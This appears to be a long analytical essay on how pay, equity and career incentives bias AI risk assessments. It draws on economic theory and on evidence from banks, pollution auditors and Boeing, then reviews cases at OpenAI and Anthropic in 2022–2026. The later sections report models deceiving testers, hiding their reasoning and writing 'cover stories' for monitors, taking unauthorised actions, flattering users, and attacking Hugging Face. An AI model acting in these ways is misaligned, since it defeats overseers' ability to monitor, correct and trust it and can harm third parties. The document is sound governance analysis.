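The red-teamer with the faulty classifier had found the fault and wanted to report it. An assessor whose pay, promotion or standing depends on the result might never look for such a fault, or might describe it more mildly. If that happens often, it weakens every view about who should decide.

Nobody appears to have measured whether incentives change what assessors report at an AI developer. But economists have worked out several ways this could happen, and researchers have found that banks and pollution auditors changed their reports when money depended on them.

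### Telling superiors what they already believe

A supervisor who can't measure an employee's work may judge it by comparing it with their own opinion. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees then have a reason to agree with whatever they think the supervisor believes. This incentive arises even if nobody asks for flattery, because the company needs to reward effort and has only the supervisor's judgement to go on.

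Here is a simplified illustration. A red-teamer's tests suggest a risk of 0.7, and she thinks her manager expects 0.3. She dislikes misreporting her results and dislikes contradicting her manager, and she minds both equally, so she picks the report *r* that minimises

(*r* − 0.7)² + (*r* − 0.3)²

The tester reports 0.5, although her honest estimate is 0.7. If the manager gives her report and his own estimate of 0.3 equal weight, he settles on 0.4, while an honest report would have moved him to 0.5. Asking more testers doesn't help if they have the same evidence and the same worries. Ten of them would each report 0.5, and the manager would grow confident in that number even though none of them believes it.

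Assessors' desire to conform pushes a risk report towards their superior's opinion. An optimistic chief executive will hear that the risk is low, and a frightened head of safety will hear that it is high. Prendergast found that a company may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also expected the desire to conform to lead to more centralised decisions, which makes sense, since there is little point in delegating to people who repeat your own views.

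Anthropic's survey of its employees about Claude Opus 4.6 could have influenced their answers, because its wording revealed what the company expected. This can happen without anyone pressuring employees. A company can easily reduce the problem by collecting staff estimates before anyone senior gives theirs.

### Neglecting work that is hard to measure

Rewarding people for measurable results creates a different problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why a company might pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well and its staff respond strongly to bonuses. According to Prendergast's (1999) survey of the field, the main reason is that people who are paid for some of their tasks put less effort into the others.

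Suppose a tester works 40 hours a week. She can run standard tests, which her manager can count, or look for dangers nobody has thought of, though she may find none for months. Suppose also that the value of her week is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each task, so she needs to do both. If she splits her time evenly, the value is 20. If a bonus for completed tests leads her to spend 36 hours on them and 4 on the search, she completes 80% more tests, but the value falls to 12.

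The assessor's report will look more thorough but probably understate the risk, because she writes little about unfamiliar dangers. A bonus for each failure she finds could instead lead her to overstate the risk by filling the report with trivial jailbreaks.

Basing an assessor's pay on an overall judgment of her work makes it depend on her manager's opinion again, which gives her a reason to agree with him. According to Prendergast's survey, companies commonly use such judgments when they can't specify every part of a job in a contract. Monitoring the manager may not help, because it can itself create yes men, as Prendergast and Topel (1993) warn in *Favoritism in Organizations*. They expect companies to rely on weaker performance pay and bureaucratic rules instead.

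### Not looking for bad news

People can also avoid a bad result by not running the test. Suppose a product manager wants to launch a model, and the executive will approve the launch unless someone shows that the risk is above 0.5. A further test has a 30% chance of showing this. Running it would lower the chance of a launch from 100% to 70%, so the manager says that the existing tests are enough.

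If the executive instead refuses to launch until someone shows the risk is below 0.5, the manager will ask for the test, because it raises the chance of a launch from zero to 70%. A lack of evidence therefore favours whatever the company does by default. When the default is to launch, the report will tend to understate the risk.

An outsider who reads the test logs can catch a team that hides a bad result, but the logs don't show which tests the team never ran. To identify those, the outsider would need a list of required tests, written before anyone knew which ones the model was likely to fail.

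Short deadlines make a limited study easier to excuse, because an assessor can truthfully say there was no time for a longer one. But such deadlines don't always favour a launch, as Anthropic's precautionary ASL-3 decision shows.

### Exaggerating, and proposing what executives will accept

A safety team that wants more caution than the executive has an incentive to overstate the risk, as in the cheap talk model. Wanting more staff or computing power may give it the same incentive, since a company is likely to give more of both to a team that keeps finding serious dangers. Product teams have an incentive to understate the risk to protect their launches.

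A safety team may also make a safeguard sound better than it is. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker who can also reject them all. The adviser wants what the decision-maker wants, but ignores the value of rejecting everything. They found that the adviser sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the decision-maker, even when both would be better off with another.

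For example, suppose an executive can launch a model immediately with no safeguard, which is worth 5.5 to the company. A new filter would make the launch worth 10 if attackers can't get around it and 2 if they can, and the two cases are equally likely. A restricted release is worth 5. Only the safety team knows whether the filter works, and it would rather have either safeguard than none.

If the team honestly recommended the restricted release when the filter doesn't work, the executive would launch immediately instead, because immediate launch is worth 5.5 to the executive and the restricted release is worth 5. The team therefore recommends the filter every time, and the executive accepts because the filter is worth 6 on average. Half the time, the company ends up with a filter that the team knows attackers can get around, although both the team and the executive would have preferred the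 restricted release.

A cautious team can overstate both how dangerous a model is and how well the team's preferred safeguard works. Readers of a risk report should be suspicious of both claims, especially if the recommended safeguard is the one that delays the launch least.

### Pay, careers and conviction at AI developers

The best-documented incentive at AI developers is equity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned stock market listing, discloses the amount at that company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that at the end of June, outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than they would cost to exercise. Holders couldn't yet exercise options accounting for about $48 billion of this. They usually have to stay at the company until they can, so an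 employee who loses their job over a disagreement could also lose a lot of money.

Anthropic doesn't disclose how this wealth is spread across its staff, so outsiders can't tell how much belongs to the people who write its Risk Reports. The total could also grow. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that people familiar with the listing expect it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

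Equity can reward recklessness, but it also gives employees a financial reason to be cautious, because a catastrophe would probably make their shares worthless. Suppose an employee has shares worth $5 million, and delaying a launch would reduce the company's value by 1%, costing the employee $50,000. If a catastrophe would wipe out the shares, the employee is better off financially with the delay whenever it removes a more than 1% chance of catastrophe.

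If a catastrophe would do 20 times as much damage as the company is worth, the public should want a delay whenever the chance of one is above 0.05%. Between 0.05% and 1%, the employee's shares give them a reason to favour a launch that the public should oppose. This gap is realistic. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure.

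Employees' incentives also depend on when they can sell their shares. An employee who is about to sell has more to lose from bad news this month than from a disaster in three years. Under the planned restrictions, eligible employees could transfer up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the annual results for 2026. Anthropic had already let selected shareholders, including current and former staff, sell shares in April 2026, and they sold about $4.7 billion worth.

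Some of the people who oversee the assessments don't have this incentive. IBTimes Australia reports that the five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust are financially disinterested. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees, who have a large financial stake, can together overrule the Trust.

Less is publicly known about promotion. The clearest examples are at OpenAI, where members of the Safety Advisory Group depend on leadership for reappointment and safety cases may count in senior leaders' performance reviews.

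Many safety staff also care about the purpose of their work, and some have resigned over safety. Someone who would resign rather than sign a false report is hard to influence with company shares. But conviction can also bias a report, because an employee who joined to prevent a catastrophe may see weak evidence of danger as strong.

An employee's principles can also favour the same conclusion as their shares. An employee who accepts Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has a sincere reason to think a launch makes the world safer, and may read ambiguous results as supporting a launch. The employee might not be able to tell whether their principles or their shares led them to that reading.

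All of this is inference from people's incentives, and even Karnofsky's first-hand account of the pressure includes no example of a changed result.

Legal incentives also affect what companies report. American investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of. The risk section of Anthropic's filing runs to about 94 pages, and most of its warnings are routine, so a reader can't easily tell which ones the company takes seriously. Despite the section's length, Mowshowitz thinks the company greatly plays down the danger of its technology.

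### Banks that were short of capital

Better evidence comes from fields where somebody can later compare a report with what happened.

| Field | What the assessor reports | What others can compare it with | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trading | How large a loss on a very bad day would be | The bank's actual daily losses | Within a few months |
| Bank lending | The chance that a borrower will default within a year | Actual defaults | After a year or more |
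| Factory pollution | The concentration of a pollutant | A second reading at the same place | Within weeks |
| Aircraft certification | What happens if a system fails | Simulator tests and accidents | Sometimes only after a crash |
| Catastrophic AI risk | The chance of a disaster that has never happened | Usually nothing | Perhaps never |

Large banks measure the risk of their own trading with *value at risk*. At the usual 99% level, this is a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators use this number to decide how much capital (money from the bank's owners that can absorb losses) the bank must hold, so a bank that reports less risk can hold less capital. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined whether banks under-report their risk when they are short of capital.

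The study used 497 quarterly observations from 16 commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, and if a bank reports its risk accurately, its losses should exceed the reported figure an average of 0.63 times per quarter. The actual average was 0.54, so the banks looked honest overall. But the average rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

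The main finding is that when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its losses exceeded the reported figure 1.17 more times in the following quarter. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected every bank in the same quarter. If weak banks took bigger risks, that would not explain this result, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger figure, and its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

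One alternative explanation is that banks in trouble had bad risk models. Begley and colleagues tested this using a rule under which regulators apply extra scrutiny, and often a higher capital requirement, to a bank whose losses exceed its reported risk figure at least five times in a year. A bank just below that limit has a strong reason to report carefully, while a bank that has just crossed it already faces much of the penalty. Incentives therefore change suddenly at the limit, even though the quality of a bank's model shouldn't. Banks just above the limit exceeded their figures almost five times as often in the next quarter as banks just below it.

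This is strong evidence that incentives affected the reports, although it covers few banks and much of the variation comes from one crisis. It doesn't show that anyone lied, because banks make many choices when they build a risk model, and each can be defensible even if together they produce a convenient number.

Stricter rules don't necessarily help. Sizova found that American banks reported less market risk, and under-reported it more often, after a regulatory change meant to capture that risk better.

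The banks did this even though regulators were counting how often losses exceeded the reported figure. An honest bank's losses should exceed its figure two or three times a year, so a pattern can become visible fairly quickly. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes how the Federal Reserve made the bank hold billions of dollars more in capital after its losses exceeded its reported risk too often. An AI developer that puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000 will probably never face such a count. AI developers would probably distort their estimates at least as much as the banks did if their incentives were as strong, but the bank study can't show whether they are.

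### Two estimates of the same borrower

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares assessments of the same risk with and without consequences for the assessor. From 2007, German banks could set their capital requirements using their own estimates of the chance that a borrower would default. Regulators approved this for one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirements for some loans but not others.

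The study used data up to 2012 from the 45 banks that adopted the new system. Many companies borrowed from more than one of them. One bank's estimate of a company's risk might affect that bank's capital requirement, while another bank's estimate for the same company in the same year did not. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been similar.

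Banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected how much capital the banks had to hold. For a company with a typical 0.38% chance of default, that would mean reporting roughly 0.27% to 0.30%. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital across all the loans under the new system. The same banks' estimates for their other loans didn't show this bias.

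The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer. This suggests that their lending staff knew about risk that the official estimates left out. The bias was larger at banks that were short of capital, and the gap between capital requirements and losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

Behn and colleagues don't think this was fraud. Estimates for existing loans didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new system. The problem was worse for loans made after the reform, so it probably developed gradually through the way banks built and used their models. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

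Banks proposed which loans to move first, and regulators approved the models they trusted most, so loans weren't assigned to the two groups at random, and the groups might have differed in other ways. Comparing estimates for the same company removes many of these differences, but perhaps not all.

The German banks gave less biased estimates when nothing depended on them, which is the best support from other fields for Karnofsky's argument for separating an assessment from its consequences. But an AI developer can't separate the two completely, because staff know that a Risk Report admitting to serious danger could alarm regulators, customers and investors, even if no rule requires the company to stop. Separating them also has a drawback, since an honest estimate doesn't protect anyone if nobody acts on it.

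### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that changing incentives can improve reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's environmental regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

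- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring pollution.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. To check the old system's accuracy, the researchers sent engineers to some factories still under it, without telling the auditors. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to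 attract attention.

The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully for the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories cut it most.

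Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. For instance, if factories still choose their auditors, repeating some of the readings will have little effect, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. The experiment lasted only two years, and about 30% of the factories in both groups submitted no audit in a given year. The researchers also note that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

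AI developers could copy most of this for the repeatable parts of an assessment. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the jailbreak tests or check whether the filters are on in a fifth of the company's products. A central fund could pay outside evaluators. Assigning them at random would be harder because few organisations can assess a frontier model, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing for the work.

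The method wouldn't work for the final estimate of catastrophic risk. In Gujarat, an engineer could usually return within a couple of weeks and measure the same chimney. An AI developer could only ask another expert for an opinion. A bonus for agreeing with that expert would reward assessors for guessing what the expert thinks, which is the problem Prendergast described.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

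The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to AI in one respect, because the assessors worked for the company whose product they assessed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers carry out certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid these *authorised representatives* while they acted for the regulator. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

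The US House transportation committee's final investigation report, published in September 2020, cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the company's authorised representatives. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had also described signs of undue pressure on these employees.

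The committee found that information had not reached the regulator. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Some authorised representatives knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

Boeing had a strong commercial incentive to let airlines move their pilots to the new aircraft without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. Describing MCAS as a major new system could have led regulators to require more training.

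This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's evidence about cause and effect. The survey shows that employees felt pressure, but not how many findings changed as a result. Investigators also chose to look at Boeing because two of its aircraft had crashed, and they might have found similar complaints at companies with good safety records. Poor communication and bad engineering assumptions also contributed to the crashes.

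Still, Boeing's representatives were in a similar position to an AI developer's safety team. Both assess a new product before anyone has much experience of using it, while their colleagues wait to sell it. The representatives had the advantage of a regulator's authority and a legal duty to act on its behalf. If they felt pressure anyway, a formal right to block a release may not be enough to protect a safety team's judgement.

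Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people large aircraft makers choose for this work, and by penalizing supervisors who interfere with them. An AI developer could copy this by having its board approve the appointment of senior assessors. But the crashes exposed Boeing's mistake within two years of the aircraft's entry into service. A developer that underestimates a catastrophic risk could avoid disaster by luck for much longer, and its board might see no reason to change anything.

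### Whether a powerful risk officer helps

If pressure from above distorts reports, giving the head of risk more power might help. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, looked for this effect at 72 large American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They gave each bank a score based on six facts:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
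- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director with financial experience sat on the board's risk committee
- whether that committee met more often than average

They measured danger by the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. When a bank's score was one standard deviation higher, this fall was 5.4% to 13.2% smaller the following year, or about 4.1% to 4.4% instead of the average 4.7%. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

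The effect is modest, and a powerful risk officer may not have caused it. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that had suffered badly in the 1998 Russian crisis had lower scores in later years than other banks, and didn't strengthen their risk management any faster. This suggests that a bank's existing culture affects both its losses and how much it listens to its risk officer. Further tests indicated that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole relationship, but Ellul and Yerramilli say the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

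The study also measured banks' losses, not the honesty of their reports. A powerful officer could reduce losses by arguing better or by stopping trades, even if no analyst's report became more accurate.

The evidence from banks offers some support for giving an AI developer's risk official, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a senior position and a board that understands the work. The details may need to differ, though. A bank scored higher if its risk officer was highly paid, because high pay indicated the officer's importance. At an AI developer, much of that pay could come as shares, which would give the officer a larger stake in the launches under review. The score also left out who could dismiss the officer.

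### How a developer could measure the effect

AI developers could study their own assessments much as Behn and colleagues studied banks. A company could give the same test results to two randomly chosen groups of qualified staff, telling one group that its ratings will count towards the launch decision and the other that they won't. If the first group consistently rated models as safer, the company would know that this difference in stakes was affecting the ratings, and roughly by how much.

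This would take a few days of staff time for each model. It wouldn't show which group was right about the risk, and both groups might still want to please the same executives. To measure the effect of that pressure, the company could have some staff send their ratings anonymously to the board or an outside evaluator. Repeating the exercise over several launches would show whether the gap widens when more revenue depends on the answer.

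## What happened when internal teams raised doubts at AI companies

No AI developer appears to have published an experiment on how stakes affect its staff's ratings, so outsiders have to use individual cases to judge how companies treat doubts. Most of the well-documented cases happened at OpenAI. This could mean that OpenAI handles doubts badly, but its incidents have also had the most publicity, and many of its current and former staff have talked to reporters.

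### Two early cases

In 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed that it had run a small test with an early version of the model and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after it found out.

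OpenAI's safety staff had to rush their testing of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. The Washington Post, which broke the story, reported that the testing took about a week, and Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* describes how the company compressed it. One insider complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

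Staff complained that they had too little time, but nobody claimed to have found a serious danger. OpenAI later published a medium risk rating for GPT-4o, and its rules at the time allowed it to release models with that rating. The results of the hurried tests may well have been right, but staff had little chance of catching a mistake in one week.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew it within days and published an unusually frank account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

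Before an update, OpenAI staff ran automated tests and safety tests, and experienced testers spent time talking to the model. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version to compare it with the old one. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for problems such as deception, but mainly to track progress.

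Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they hadn't identified the fault. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy for a while, yet nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to choose between its metrics and the testers' unease, and it launched the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call" but did not name the person who made it.

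OpenAI's choice is understandable, because a company that held back every update somebody disliked would rarely release anything. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that weird models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky".

But OpenAI gave the metrics much more weight than they deserved. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, so its automated scores would have looked much the same whether or not the model was sycophantic. The A/B test was arguably misleading, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI also suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped to cause the problem. It had therefore used its users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked.

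Here is a rough calculation. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease raises the chance of a fault from 10% to

0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%

Good scores on tests that can't detect the fault shouldn't change this number. If a week's delay would let the testers find the fault, waiting is worthwhile as long as a faulty release would be more than about three times as harmful as the delay.

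Delaying the update would have done little harm, because users already had a working GPT-4o and OpenAI expected the changes to be fairly subtle. The launch also turned out to be fairly easy for OpenAI to reverse. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It could not have recovered so easily if it had published the model's weights.

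OpenAI then said its safety review would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the launch process.

Under the new rule, an executive can no longer dismiss a tester's impression just because it isn't a number. But testers still can't veto a launch, and OpenAI didn't specify who decides whether an impression is strong enough to stop one.

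### The warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack

Some months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed the company's top executives to say they worried it wasn't properly monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), whose reporters saw the messages. The workers say OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

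In the full article, carried by DT Next, two OpenAI employees said staff had spent months raising concerns about testing and had also asked about vulnerabilities in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly.

It is less clear who decided to carry on. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman wasn't closely involved. The article does not identify the executives who answered the emails. Altman has the final say over releases, but this decision was about how to run tests, so it may never have reached him.

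A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that OpenAI takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said the company recognised "a need to move faster".

The story should be read with some care because the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and employees who warned of trouble have an interest in looking prescient. But OpenAI's own statements support the substance of the warning. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

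OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had much of the protection it needed but hadn't applied it to its own tests. Testers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards, because they want to find out what a model can do. That justifies letting the model try dangerous things in an isolated environment, but not leaving it unmonitored.

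Heeding the emails might not have prevented the attack, because more monitoring produces more alerts, which somebody has to read and act on. Even with the monitoring it had, OpenAI got some early signals and didn't respond to them in time.

Outside security researchers told the Times that they also had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey called it "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths, but he later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire private chat history on a compromised device. OpenAI fixed it only after one of the foundation's researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Both groups had found specific flaws that OpenAI could confirm and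 fix, while the two employees were warning about what might happen if nobody was watching, which is harder to demonstrate in advance.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI responded much faster to a doubt that came from its formal testing. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026, from several days of test results and expert opinions, that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and announced this the next day.

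A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring, without waiting for proof that Astra could do either. It didn't name the person who ordered these steps.

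OpenAI imposed these restrictions on Astra because of test results. Its two-week pause in training was a separate decision, which the company attributes to the Hugging Face attack, an actual failure in which Astra played no part.

Over the next three weeks, staff collected better evidence. They suspected that Astra might have seen during training the flaws used in an existing test, so they built a new one from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

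On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical but that its safeguards were good enough for release. It supported the second finding with more tests. When staff set traps that invited a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's other filters would have to catch the remaining 8.5%.

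The doubt was therefore correct by OpenAI's own standards, and the company took 25 days to settle it. OpenAI still released Astra, though somewhat later, and at first only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Some outsiders thought OpenAI should have acted earlier. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a lawyer at Encode AI, an advocacy group, and the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, who both believed that the model behind the Hugging Face attack already met the Critical definition. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's specific questions. It could have argued that one victim doesn't amount to "many" critical systems, but the other half of the definition requires a new kind of attack, not many targets. The critics could point to a real break-in, which is in some ways better evidence than a test score, but they had no role in deciding which threshold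 a model has crossed.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI cancelled the model at the end of September over its deceptiveness and unauthorised actions, and that the company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns.

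GPT-6.1 Astra also had an advantage that customers would pay for. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorisation and "avoiding laziness". In a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the new model was better than earlier ones on laziness, meaning it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. An assistant that stops to ask permission at every step isn't much use, so a product manager would have had a reasonable argument for launching.

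Tests can measure how often a model oversteps its authorisation and how often it gives up, but the company has to decide how much of one to accept in exchange for less of the other. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI hasn't published what the bar was, whether it set the bar before seeing the results, or who made the final decision. The outcome fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update that a model's behaviour can block its launch.

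OpenAI gave up less by cancelling than it might have, because customers already had a recent model in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI also planned to keep the base model, look for the cause of the faults and train the model further, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. He thought Anthropic had a clear lead at the time with Claude Opus 5.5, so cancelling did give OpenAI's main rival some extra time ahead.

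Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the launch of the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, includes a section on deception. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due sometime in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade.

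### Staff who doubt that some models can be released at all

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

Citing tests as part of their evidence, the sources told Mills that some internal models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. Companies rely heavily on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, so such concealment would weaken many of the safeguards that OpenAI adopted over the summer.

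One researcher predicted that if companies keep making models smarter, the models will eventually be able to trick their developers. No test can confirm this in advance, because a model that deceived its testers would pass. Executives who demand better evidence of this danger may never get it, even if the danger is real.

Some sources describe the problem as fixable, while others call for a complete stop to training new models. Another proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and sell only products built with their help. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Anthropic similarly wrote in its reply to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

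Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Neither company's reply addresses a more personal complaint from several employees that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are and might choose profit over safety.

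It's hard to know how widespread these views are. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it's a small share of the thousands of people the two companies employ, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Employees satisfied with their company's precautions have little reason to call a reporter, but some who share the doubts will have kept quiet to protect their jobs.

Amodei announced a pause in Anthropic's general releases the same month. This is close to what some of the sources wanted, but their objections may not have caused it. Two members of Congress also responded to the article. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

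### Comparing the cases

| Case | Evidence behind the doubt | Were the doubters part of the formal review? | Cost of waiting | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | None reported before the test | The safety board was, but nobody consulted it | Probably low | Ran the test anyway |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Too little time for testing | Yes | A missed launch date | Launched on time |
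| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' impressions | Yes, but they couldn't block the launch | Low | Launched, then withdrew the update |
| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Gaps in monitoring | Unclear, since they emailed executives | Slower tests and perhaps later launches | Added no protections, according to the employees |
| Astra, August 2026 | Test scores and expert opinion | Yes | Several weeks of delayed work | Restricted work, then released with limits |
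| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test scores | Yes | About two and a half to seven weeks | Cancelled the release |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Deception in tests, and forecasts | Mostly unknown | Possibly years of lost revenue | Anthropic paused general releases, and the debate continues |

OpenAI acted on doubts about both Astra models when its own formal tests supported those doubts, probably because executives take test results seriously. A chief executive can defend a delay to investors much more easily with a failed test than with a tester's bad feeling, and the product team can't dismiss a failed test as one person's opinion.

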